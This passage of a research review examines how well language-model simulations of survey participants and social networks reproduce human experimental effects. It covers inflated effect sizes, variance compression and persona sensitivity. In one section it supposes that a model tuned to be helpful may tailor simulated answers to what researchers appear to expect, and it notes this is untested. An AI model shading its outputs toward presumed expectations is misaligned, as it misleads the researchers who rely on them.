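Simulations were also little more accurate about effects in the countries where they matched the answers more closely. Li and Ji found a rank correlation of only 0.10 across countries between the error in answers and the error in effects. In the earlier version's results for GPT, only Saudi Arabia and Venezuela were among both the ten countries with the smallest errors in answers and the ten with the smallest errors in effects. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the 62 countries would share 1.6 on average.

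Noise explains some of this weak relationship. Venezuela had 110 participants, about nine per condition, so the human effects there are very imprecise and its place on the list may be luck. The two kinds of accuracy may still be related, but in these data, how closely the simulated answers matched a country's real answers gave almost no usable information about the effects measured there.

How well the simulated answers matched a group's real answers was sometimes a useful guide to how accurate the effects would be for that group, but sometimes it was misleading. The table gives Claude 3 Haiku's results with the ordinary prompt. A positive number means the error was larger for the group named first.

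| Comparison | Difference in answer error (points) | Difference in effect error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning and left-leaning people | +5.3 | +9.4 |
| Men and women | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| People of high and low social status | −1.2 | +3.9 |
| Countries with high and low internet access | +1.8 | −2.4 |

Claude predicted both answers and effects less accurately for right-leaning people. For high-status people, it predicted answers more accurately than for low-status people, but effects less accurately. An organisation that checked only the answers would have concluded that the simulation was most accurate for high-status people.

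Li and Ji repeated their analysis on two other climate experiments. One, by Spampatti and colleagues, tested six ways of protecting people against climate disinformation in 12 countries. The other, by Većkalov and colleagues, tested two messages about the scientific consensus in 27 countries. In both experiments, the prompt with the lowest error in answers was not the prompt with the lowest error in effects, and effects were not consistently more accurate in countries where the answers matched better.

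Other parts of the main result did not hold in the other experiments. In Spampatti's experiment, the language models predicted both answers and effects less accurately than the regressions did, and few-shot prompting reduced both errors. In Većkalov's, the language models were about as accurate as the regressions on both. Together, the three experiments support the claim that realistic answers don't reliably indicate accurate effects, but not a general rule that better answers make effects worse or that language models will usually have twice the regressions' error.

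### When simulated people act on their beliefs

The simulations also overstated how closely attitudes relate to behaviour. Among the participants, the correlation between tree planting and belief in climate change was only 0.11. In GPT's simulation it was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt, 0.49 with few-shot prompting and 0.75 with the value-belief-norm prompt. Li and Ji asked about each outcome in a separate query, so the model wasn't simply keeping its answers consistent with earlier ones.

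The effects showed the same pattern. In people, an intervention's effect on belief was essentially unrelated to its effect on tree planting (a correlation of −0.03). With the value-belief-norm prompt, the correlation was 0.82. The prompt that most improved the effects on attitudes also exaggerated the link between attitudes and action the most. This isn't very surprising, since the theory behind the prompt is that beliefs lead to action.

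People's profiles predict their beliefs much better than their tree planting. Todorova and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on 19 facts about people and their countries, and it explained 57 percent of the variation in belief but only 10 percent of the variation in tree planting. Political orientation and the perceived scientific consensus, both of which Li and Ji included in their profiles, helped to predict belief but had no significant relationship with tree planting. Age was the best predictor of planting, with older people completing more pages. If a language model uses the same facts in the same way to predict both belief and action, it will produce simulated people who act on their beliefs much more than real people do.

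The simulated tree-planting scores were inaccurate even for individuals. They were off by 40 to 43 points on average, while predicting the human average for everyone would have been off by at most about 43 points, the standard deviation of the human scores.

Tree planting also took time, which is not a constraint for simulated participants. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that the interventions that seemed to reduce planting also took the longest to complete, such as writing a letter. They suggest that people had limited time for the whole survey. When they adjusted for the time each intervention took, five interventions increased planting. A language model receives the intervention as text, so the intervention doesn't use up its simulated participants' time or patience.

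Making climate change feel closer in time and place, which reduces its "psychological distance", raised belief more than any other intervention but seemed to reduce tree planting. A campaign planner who relied on a simulation in which belief and action rise together might choose this intervention to get more trees planted.

A model's predictions of how its agents will behave can also be wrong. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compared models' predictions of how a persona's traits would affect its generosity in a trust game with the amounts those models' agents gave. Including the rules of the game in the question did not bring the two closer. Asking a model how its agents will behave is therefore no substitute for running them, and neither replaces a comparison with people.

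### Was the model responding to the message?

Inaccurate effects could mean that the model responded only to the topic of the interventions and not to their content. To test this, Li and Ji chose one intervention of each type and wrote three new versions of its text. One paraphrased the original, one removed its persuasive force and one reversed its argument. For example, the original social-norms text reported that more people than ever were changing their lifestyles. The version without persuasive force reported that people around the world showed varied patterns, and the reversed version reported that fewer people were making changes.

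Removing the persuasive force from the texts lowered GPT's error on belief, measured against the original text's effect on people, by 4.5 points for the scientific-consensus text, 2.3 for the social-norms text and 1.2 for a text asking people to imagine their lives in 2030. The model was clearly responding to evidence and argument, but too strongly, since it estimated the original texts' effects more accurately when it was given the unpersuasive versions.

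The change was smallest for the text about 2030, which relies mostly on the reader's imagination to persuade. GPT also overestimated the effects of this type of intervention the most. With the ordinary prompt, its estimates were too high by an average of 10.1 points for belief and 6.2 for policy support, compared with 3.3 and 3.8 for interventions based on culture and group norms. The interventions that worked best on people, for both belief and policy support, also relied on imagination. The simulation may therefore have correctly identified the most effective type of intervention but greatly overestimated its effects.

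Changes to the text had less coherent effects on the tree-planting estimates. Li and Ji then added a sentence to the prompt explaining that behaviour often changes less, or more slowly, than views do. The error on tree planting fell from 1.36 to 1.20 points for the consensus text and hardly changed for the norms text. For the text about 2030, it rose from 0.24 to 0.88 because the model now underestimated the effect. These errors were small to begin with, so the test had little room to show an improvement, but it does show that a general warning can overcorrect a nearly correct estimate.

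### Does a better match ever help?

Matching survey totals is weak evidence that a model has simulated individual people. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) compared panels of simulated respondents with the much simpler method of asking the same model directly what share of the population would choose each answer. Averaged over twenty repetitions, direct questioning produced about half the panels' error (6.27 against 12.39), and it did better in all nine comparisons. The panels could also miss common experiences completely. With two of the five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, while 22 percent of real respondents had. If a model can match the totals without simulating any respondents, a match does not show that its simulated respondents would react to an intervention as people do.

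A realistic spread of answers is more useful, at least for Cohen's d, because too little variation inflates it. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had larger errors in d than a smaller base model and also matched the distribution of human answers less well. In one of the studies, each of these three models gave identical answers within a condition.

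When Park and colleagues moved their digital twins from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5, the twins matched more of people's survey answers but exaggerated the effects more. Matching more individual answers doesn't necessarily make the spread of answers more realistic, and only the spread enters directly into the calculation of the effect size d. Even with a realistic spread, d can be wrong because the averages in the two groups can have different biases.

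Li and Ji's figures should not be applied to current models. Their three models were small, cheap versions from 2024 and 2025, and all three experiments were about climate change. In tests by Shao and colleagues, the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 made different errors, the worst of which was an underestimate. Nobody has yet repeated Li and Ji's full comparison of answers and effects with models of that generation. But the algebra holds for any model, so a newer model's effects need to be tested as well as its answers.

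Such a test is easiest for interventions that researchers have already studied. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) examines simulated versions of the experiments that companies run to compare two product designs. It shows that the simulations give the correct human effect only under assumptions about how simulated answers relate to human ones. Nobody can verify those assumptions in advance for an entirely new treatment, so simulation is hardest to justify for the treatments where it would save the most work.

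## Why do simulated effects come out too large?

Knowing why simulated effects are too large would let researchers judge whether a correction that worked on old experiments would also suit a new one. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation of the answers, so it can be too large because the simulated difference is too large, the simulated answers vary too little, or both.

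### Answers that vary too little

Simulated people differ from one another less than real people do, a problem called variance compression. This inflates Cohen's d, which is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. If the simulated difference is exactly right but the standard deviation is only 40 percent of the human one, d is 2.5 times too large. Peng and colleagues found compression in nearly all the outcomes on which they tested digital twins.

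*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured compression on 10,000 answers to the World Values Survey from 12 countries. Each model received a description, about 60 words long, of a real respondent's age, religion, trust in others and how traditional their values were. The table gives the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones, and how this would change d if the raw difference were right. Tulu 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 tuned to follow instructions.

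| Model | Simulated ÷ human standard deviation | d multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, before tuning | 1.22 | 0.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after instruction tuning | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 1.1 |

Some cases are much more extreme than these averages. Ziaei trained a later version of Tulu 3 on other answers from the same survey, which made it the most accurate model in the study. Yet its answers for Nigeria had only 11 percent of the human spread, enough to multiply d by nine. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, GPT-4o answered "never" for everybody, although Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Because GPT-4o's answers had no spread, d can't be calculated for them.

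Some loss of variance is unavoidable when a model gives its best guess about each person. If the facts in a profile explain a quarter of the variance in people's answers, even perfect guesses will have only half the human standard deviation (√0.25 = 0.5). *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that conventional statistical models also lost variance, severely for questions of personal judgement but only slightly for partisan ones. To reproduce the human spread, a simulation has to draw at random from the answers that people with the same profile would give.

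Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, is one way to increase variance, but it had little effect in two models that Ziaei trained on the survey. Going from 0 to 1 raised the ratio only from 0.50 to 0.51 in one model and from 0.62 to 0.65 in the other. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), however, names temperature as one cause of reduced variance. The two findings may be compatible, because temperature matters most when a model receives the same prompt many times and, at zero, gives almost the same answer every time. Ziaei's prompts already differed from person to person, and the higher temperature changed only 4 to 7 percent of the answers.

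Compression also causes false positives in experiments, because a difference of a given size is more likely to be statistically significant when answers vary less. Ye and colleagues ran 53 significance tests on simulated experiments. Where people had shown no significant effect, the three leading models and a smaller base model correctly showed none in only 2 to 5 cases. The team's own model, trained to match the spread of human answers, did so in 14. But it also missed more of the effects that people did show, finding 20 while the other models found 29 to 31.

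Compression inflates d only if it shrinks the spread within the two groups by a larger proportion than the difference between their means. If a simulation halves every answer's distance from the middle of the scale, it halves both, and d stays the same.

### What the factor of 0.56 contains

Compression is also unlikely to explain the whole excess in Park's digital twins, whose effects with Opus 5.5 were typically 5.2 times too large. If the raw differences had been right, the twins' answers would have needed less than a fifth of the human spread to inflate the effects that much. Their survey answers kept more than four-fifths of it, though their answers in the experiments may have varied less.

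Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 overestimated effects across 70 survey experiments, which is the clearest evidence that raw differences can be too large. The preprint gives the errors in percentage points, so dividing by too small a standard deviation can't have caused them.

The preprint's correction factor of 0.56 might suggest that GPT-4 exaggerated effects by 1 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.8 times. That is too high. If the factor is a calibration slope, it equals the correlation (0.85 in the preprint) times the observed spread divided by the predicted spread, so

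spread of predictions ÷ spread of observed effects = 0.85 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.5

The rest of the correction is regression to the mean. Some of the highest predictions are high because of errors, so the real effects tend to be less extreme. If GPT-4's predictions had the same spread as the observed effects, the best correction would still be to multiply them by 0.85. A prediction of 10 points comes down to 8.5 because the forecasts are imperfect, and then to 5.6 because they are too spread out.

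Some of that extra spread is random error. For experiments with an observed effect of 10 points, the same figures imply an average prediction of about 13 points (10 × 0.85 × 1.5).

These estimates are approximate because they assume that the team calculated 0.56 as an ordinary slope, and they ignore sampling noise in the human results. If the correlation between the predictions and the true effects were 0.9, the predictions would be 1.6 times as spread out as the true effects, and a true effect of 10 points would get an average prediction of about 14.5 points.

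Any explanation must also account for differences between models. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) compared language models with 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some of the people saw a label beside each headline giving an AI system's verdict, such as "Unverified" or "Accurate". After allowing for political affiliation, the labels explained about 0.3 percent of the variance in people's ratings, 0.2 percent in GPT-5.2's and 16.8 percent in those of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. These figures correspond to effect sizes (d) of roughly 0.1 for people and 0.9 for Llama.

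Compression may explain some of Llama's excess, since these percentages also depend on how much the ratings vary. GPT-5.2's effects, however, were close to those in people even when measured in raw points. All three models that Hoq and Weninger tested received the same prompts, so simulating participants from short profiles doesn't inflate effects in every model.

### Simulated participants read everything

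People skim survey texts, while a language model processes the whole prompt. If a message moves its readers by 6 points but a third of participants ignore it, the average effect is 4 points. A simulation in which everyone reads the message gives 6 points, or 1.5 times the true effect. Inattention could therefore produce an overestimate about as large as GPT-4's.

Gui and Toubia (2023) provide some indirect evidence for this explanation in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They simulated shoppers deciding whether to buy a product at various prices. When the prompt for Coca-Cola also gave a competitor's price, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competing drink and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers often don't compare prices, and they also care about other things, such as taste. Mentioning the competitor's price in the prompt seems to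 have made the simulated shoppers give it far too much weight.

Hoq and Weninger's result for GPT-5.2 is only slight evidence against the explanation, because people can read a one-word label with almost no effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated how much a climate message changed beliefs, which is harder to explain this way because the message was short but people responded to it strongly. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) lists the absence of attention problems as an advantage of simulated participants, but this was an assumption rather than a finding.

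A direct test would randomly assign people to an ordinary survey or to one that made them read the text closely, for example with a timer and questions about its content. If inattention explains the excess, close reading should bring the human effect up to the simulated one. If the model exaggerates for other reasons, most of the gap should remain. Selecting the participants who happened to read carefully wouldn't be enough, because they may differ from the rest in other ways. There seems to be no published test of this kind, so the attention explanation is still conjecture.

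### The prompt gives the test away

A prompt that presents an argument about climate change and then asks about climate change makes the researcher's hypothesis easy to guess. Human participants sometimes change their answers to fit what they think a researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. A model trained to be helpful might do something similar.

Gui and Toubia's main experiment seems to count against the idea that telling a model about the test makes its answers worse. They simulated decisions about 40 supermarket products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal one, and compared them with the choices of about 1,000 people. One prompt presented the model simply as a customer who saw a price, while the other explained that the researchers had chosen the price at random. The explanation reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1 percent and more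 than 60 percent.

However, the second prompt also told the model that it was an expert in predicting customers' behaviour. The improvement may have come from asking the model to predict behaviour instead of acting it out, which may also explain some of the success of the direct forecasts in Vivalt's study. The error was also measured on the share of people who would buy at each price, so it doesn't show whether the effect of price became larger or smaller.

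Researchers could separate these explanations by testing all four combinations of role (customer or forecaster) and prompt (with or without the design). They could also tell some simulated participants that the researchers expect the opposite result. If the model's answers follow what the researchers appear to expect, the effect should shrink or reverse. There seems to be no published test of this kind either, so it is still unknown whether demand effects inflate simulated results.

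Gui and Toubia suggest a different cause, which is that changing the treatment also changes what the model assumes about everything else. Lin and colleagues found the same problem with statements about immigration. When Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in what the customer had paid last time, it gave higher past prices when the current price was higher. It did the same for competitors' prices. But such assumptions don't always inflate effects. A high price looks less expensive if everything else costs more too, and in this simulation customers were less willing to buy at very low prices than at moderate ones.

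### Personas as stereotypes

A model given a Republican persona may produce the reaction of a stereotypical Republican. This could badly distort the differences between groups without changing the average effect. Suppose a message really raises support by 4 points among Democrats and 2 among Republicans, but the simulation gives 7 and −1. With equal numbers in each party, the average is 3 points in both cases.

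In Hoq and Weninger's experiment, people rated headlines that favoured their own side 0.50 points higher than headlines that favoured the other side. The gap was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for the open model Gemma 2 9B and almost zero for Llama. Llama exaggerated the effect of the labels most, but its baseline ratings were the least partisan. The labels' effect still varied more with political affiliation in Gemma and Llama than in people, which is some sign of stereotyping.

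To test whether personas inflate the average effect, Liu and colleagues removed them in some of their simulations of classic studies. Their score for agreement on effect size, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.10 without a description of the participant and 0.15 with demographic details (averages calculated from their published scores). Adding the details improved the score for nine of the ten models. This is evidence against personas as the main source of the errors, though the score also falls when effects are too small or in the wrong direction. Comparing the raw differences with and without personas would be a cleaner test.

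### An inflated literature

Studies with striking results are easier to publish, and their first estimates are often too high. For example, people offer more money in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer, than in the dictator game, where the other player has no say. The original study that Liu and colleagues used found a standardized difference of 1.58 between the two games, but the later estimates Liu and colleagues list range from about 0.4 to 1.1. A model trained on this literature might learn that every nudge and framing works well.

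Models reproduce some famous results, such as the default effect in Peng's twins. But the twins didn't show two other well-known effects in consumer choice: the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular, and the compromise effect, in which people favour the middle option. The low scores in Liu's study are also evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because a model that merely repeated the original published estimates would have scored well.

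This explanation is plausible but unproven. It could be tested on experiments where the original estimate was much too high and a large replication has since given a better one. If the literature causes the inflation, simulated effects should be closer to the original estimate than to the replication. They should also be less inflated for new kinds of treatment with no literature. Liu and colleagues collected both original and later estimates for their studies, but their scores don't show which ones the simulations were closer to.

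### Tuning for helpful answers

Developers train a base model to continue text, then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. There is good evidence that tuning narrows the range of answers. In Ziaei's comparison, the first stage of tuning cut the spread from 1.22 to 0.59 times the human level, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Later stages barely changed the spread. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar narrowing on factual questions. When one model answered each question ten times, the base version gave an average of 9.3 distinct answers and the tuned version gave 3.6.

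The tuning objective seems to matter. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), training a model to reproduce human responses brought its variation closer to the human level, but training it to favour them over its own responses had a smaller and less consistent effect. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is probably not the main cause. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* reports that removing this training increased variation in one model and reduced it in another.

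Narrower answers can sometimes be an advantage. *SimBench* reports that tuned models do better than base models on questions where most people agree, but worse where people disagree. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that tuning helped models reproduce the conclusions of nine experiments in operations management. These conclusions were about statistical significance, which is easier to reach when answers vary less, so narrower answers may have contributed to that success.

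Tuning could also inflate raw differences if it makes a model give everybody the most common answer. Suppose 45 percent of people accept an offer in the control group and 55 percent in the treated group. If every simulated person gives their group's majority answer, nobody accepts in the control group and everybody does in the treated group, so the simulated effect is 100 points instead of 10. If the real shares are 10 and 20 percent, nobody accepts in either simulated group and the effect disappears. Park's power experiment looked like the first case, because almost everyone within each group agreed but the two groups made opposite choices.

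If this explanation is right, effects should be most inflated where people are evenly divided and too small where nearly everybody agrees. Under the attention explanation, in which simulated people simply read more carefully, effects should be too large in both cases.

A direct test would run the same experiments on one model before and after tuning and report the raw differences and standard deviations separately. Ziaei made the before-and-after comparison only for survey answers. Ye and colleagues simulated experiments, but they compared different models, and their errors in d don't separate inflated raw differences from reduced standard deviations. There is strong evidence that tuning makes answers less varied, which tends to inflate d, but its effect on raw differences is still conjecture.

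## Can a simulated society predict what a real group will do?

In a simulated survey, each agent answers without seeing the other agents' answers. If every agent is 2 points too favourable to a policy, the average is 2 points too high, however many agents there are. In a simulated society, one agent's output goes into other agents' prompts, so a single error can affect every later output.

*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of such simulations, distinguishes three possible results of errors in individual agents' behaviour. The error in the group outcome may stay in proportion to the individual errors, or it may grow much faster. The agents may also drift towards the model's default opinion until they all agree, so the simulation looks stable but is consistently wrong. Individual errors can also cancel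 out. If agents are too keen to visit a bar but dislike crowds, the early arrivals will keep the others away.

### Small errors near a tipping point

Suppose 100 people in a town of 100,000 start using a new app, and each new user mentions it to 10 others. If 9 percent of those others take it up, each user persuades 0.9 people on average. The first 100 users bring in 90, who bring in 81, and so on. The total approaches

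100 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1,000

If 11 percent take it up, each user persuades 1.1 people, so each round is larger than the last until many of the people who hear about the app already have it. With random mixing, the standard epidemic formula gives a final total of about 18,000 users. A survey researcher would be pleased with agents whose answers were within 2 percentage points of the truth, but here an error of that size can change the prediction from the app fading away to the app spreading.

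The table shows what happens when a simulation slightly overestimates how many people each user persuades.

| People persuaded per user, real | People persuaded per user, simulated | Final users, real | Final users, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 200 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| 2.0 | 2.2 | 80,000 | 84,000 |

The simulation's forecast is roughly right far from the tipping point of 1 but 18 times too high near it. No single correction factor works for all three rows, so the kind of rescaling that improved GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments would not work here.

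A simulation whose agents are too alike can also predict the wrong outcome, even if the agents are right on average. Suppose 100 people are each willing to join a protest once enough others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person joins, then the second, and eventually all 100. If a simulation gives everybody the average requirement of 49.5 people, nobody joins. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied models of this kind in 1978, and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites them as evidence that simple individual rules can have unpredictable collective results. Language models usually produce too little variation, so this is a serious problem for simulated societies.

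Researchers can still predict what a group of agents will do from the agents' individual responses, if they measure those responses in the right context. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied agents that decided whether to share a post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. The decision depended on the total number of contacts as well as the proportion who had shared the post, so two out of four had a different effect from ten out of twenty. Baumann and Starnini mispredicted how far posts would spread when they ignored the number of contacts, but when they included it, they predicted the spread in full simulations, including the tipping points. Their predictions were about groups of language models, not people, but researchers could measure people's responses in the same way and compare them with the agents'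 before running a full simulation.

### One way to produce a pattern

Researchers built artificial societies long before language models existed. In a traditional agent-based model, the programmer writes the rules that each simulated individual follows, then observes what happens when many individuals interact. The best-known example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two kinds of household live on a grid and a household moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even if every household is content with only a third of its neighbours being of its own kind, the grid usually separates into large blocks of one kind.

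Modellers call this generative sufficiency, meaning that the rules are enough to produce the pattern. Schelling's model shows that strong segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, but not that mild preferences segregated any particular city. Landlords who turn away one group would produce a similar pattern, and so would income differences between the groups if rich and poor live in different areas.

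The cause matters when someone wants to intervene. If landlords' discrimination is responsible, enforcing the law against it should help, but in a simulation driven by households' preferences, the same policy would have no effect. A model based on either cause could match today's map perfectly, yet the two would lead to opposite advice about enforcement.

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* applies this argument to language models. It borrows an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, who points out that two sticks with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, although most people don't multiply that way. The paper sorts simulations into four levels according to what their makers have specified:

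- Level 0: a simulation with no defined pattern to reproduce, such as a sandbox in which agents post freely.
- Level 1: a defined pattern that the simulation can produce, such as polarized discussion.
- Level 2: a hypothesis about the cause, stating which part of the simulation stands for which part of the real process.
- Level 3: evidence for that hypothesis, such as agents whose opinions come from survey data, or a test showing that polarization falls when the modeller weakens the feed algorithm.

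A Level 1 simulation may still forecast well. A barometer predicts the weather without causing it, and anyone can check its record, but moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Similarly, a simulation's record of matching past outcomes gives little support to its forecast of an untried policy's effects, unless there is also reason to think it gets the causes right.

The paper also separates validating the agents from validating the simulation. Researchers often show that their agents remember facts, stay in character or seem believable, and then treat the behaviour of the whole society as validated too. In a traditional model, failing such checks would indicate a bug, and passing them would not show whether the society resembled a real one. Language-model agents may also reproduce memorized patterns that their interactions would not otherwise produce.

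Agent-based modelling had this problem earlier. The paper cites the philosophers Robert Northcott and Anna Alexandrova, who observed that the Prisoner's Dilemma had been the subject of more than 16,000 articles since 1960 but had largely failed to explain real social phenomena. In the game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Researchers also often use the game to test language models.

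### A human experiment with the same game

The clearest evidence that agents can produce a human pattern in a non-human way comes from *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026). The study re-created a large experiment in which people repeatedly played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. One network was a regular grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, the neighbours changed every round.

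The team tried nine open-weight models on the grid, and their behaviour varied widely. Llama 4 came closest to the human level of cooperation, so the team used it for the rest of the study. Cooperation among its agents followed the same overall course as in the human experiment, falling quickly and then levelling off. The table gives the average share of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

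| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The averages are within 10 points of the human ones, but the agents were too alike in every condition, and on the grid their spread was less than half as large as people's. The effects are less accurate than the averages. Changing the neighbours every round lowered human cooperation by about 8 points on both networks. Among the agents, it lowered cooperation by 5 points on the grid and raised it by 5 on the uneven network. (These differences are calculated from the table, and since the simulated averages seem to come from one run each, chance may explain some of the discrepancy.)

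The agents also responded differently from people to their neighbours' choices. People's willingness to cooperate changed steadily with the share of their neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round. The agents often reacted more sharply, and on the grid, those that had just defected responded in the opposite direction to people. The simulation would therefore be an unreliable test of whether a few committed cooperators could revive cooperation, because the result depends on how agents respond to neighbours who cooperate.

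Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced 20 percent of the agents with players that chose at random, since some people in the original experiment may have done so. With fixed neighbours, this brought the simulated ups and downs from round to round closer to the human ones, but the agents' rules still didn't match those of the humans.

### Rewriting a persona

A simulation's result is hard to interpret if it depends on choices that shouldn't matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested for this with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave every agent the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, but wrote it as a plain paragraph, a bullet list or a table. They ran each version 30 times.

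Two GPT-5.2 agents playing each other cooperated in 98.2 percent of rounds with the paragraph and 23.0 percent with the bullet list. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether strategic agents learn to cooperate, depending on which format they happened to use.

Interaction between agents made the problem worse. The same change of format shifted cooperation by an average of 27 points against four opponents with fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the other player's last move. It shifted cooperation by 75 points when two agents played each other, probably because each agent's defection gave the other a reason to defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also became more sensitive to format when they played against copies of themselves. DeepSeek V3.2 became slightly less sensitive, and no change of persona format shifted its cooperation by more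 than 8 points.

The layout of the persona mattered most, which would have been hard to guess in advance. Describing the game in moral terms or in terms of risk changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19 points, and presenting the history of play differently changed it by up to 6.

The team found similar effects in a simulated social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Switching GPT-5.2's personas from bullet points to prose left 99.7 percent of the agents' choices to post, reply or stay silent unchanged. But the agents chose the same person to reply to or repost only 55 percent of the time, and they more often chose people they disagreed with. This lowered the network's assortativity, a measure of how strongly agents favour like-minded others, by 0.19. In the team's earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*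 (2026), connecting more like-minded agents to each other at the start raised the same measure by 0.15. Rewriting the personas therefore changed assortativity about as much as changing the network's initial structure did.

Real players can't cooperate in both 98 and 23 percent of rounds, so at least one of the formats must be very inaccurate. Neither paper compares the agents with people, so the results don't show which format is more accurate.

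Adding more agents doesn't seem to help a simulation reproduce known effects. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports that success depended on the model and the wording of the role instruction, but not on the number of agents or their background information. The simulations also failed to reproduce outcomes that the models predicted when asked directly. This agrees with evidence from individual experiments that a direct forecast can be more accurate than a simulation of the participants.

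### Simulated social media

Platforms rarely let outsiders experiment on their feeds, so simulating social media is among the most popular uses of interacting agents. Several studies tested different feed algorithms and found that simulated users split into hostile camps almost regardless of the algorithm, which suggests that social media are very hard to fix.

Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, suspected that the personas were responsible. They simulated a Twitter-like platform with 500 GPT-4o-mini agents, whose personas came from an American election survey. A typical persona described a strong Democrat and included how the person had voted and whom they loved and hated. At each of 5,000 steps, an agent saw ten posts, half of them from accounts it followed and half chosen to favour the other party. It could repost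 one, share a news story or do nothing. If it reposted, it could also follow the author.

With the full personas, almost no agent followed anybody from the other party. On the real Twitter, 20 to 33 percent of partisans' follows crossed party lines. Michailidis and Santos then removed the lists of loves and hates, the party label and the past vote, one after another, and ran each version ten times. They measured segregation with the E-I index:

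E-I index = (links between parties − links within parties) ÷ all links

The index is −1 if nobody follows the other side and 0 if half of all links cross party lines. The Twitter figures correspond to values between −0.60 and −0.34. Removing both the lists and the party label raised the index significantly, and removing the past vote raised it further, even though the agents still had liberal or conservative views. Deleting the same details only from the public profiles that other agents saw made no significant difference. The model seems to have treated "You hate Donald Trump" as an instruction to apply to every choice, while a real person with that opinion might still follow a Republican who posts about football.

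Removing details until the index matched Twitter's still wouldn't show that the agents would respond to a new feed algorithm as people do.

The choice of model can have a similar influence. People tend to rate a claim as truer if they have seen it before. This illusory truth effect may help false news spread. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested whether simulated users share this tendency. Each agent looked through five short feeds that all contained the same post, then rated that post's claim and three new ones from 1 to 7. The agents gave 336,000 ratings in total, covering truth, importance, interest and sentiment. The table shows how much repetition changed two of these four measures.

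| Model | Change in truth rating | Change in importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Only Gemma showed a large effect that was strongest for truth. With Qwen, repetition made claims seem more important as well as truer, which looks more like a general preference for the familiar. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest using Gemma to simulate misinformation, but they didn't run the same test on people, so they can't say whether its one-point increase matches the human effect. All four models are small, and the agents only read feeds and didn't interact. Still, if belief affects sharing, a rumour could spread among Gemma agents and die out among GPT-5 Nano agents, as in the app example.

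Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, compared simulated users with real ones on X (formerly Twitter). Using political posts in English and German from the first half of 2023, they asked a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to write what a particular politician would post or how a particular user would reply. They tested two versions of the model, one given only examples in its prompt and one fine-tuned (trained further) on real posts and replies.

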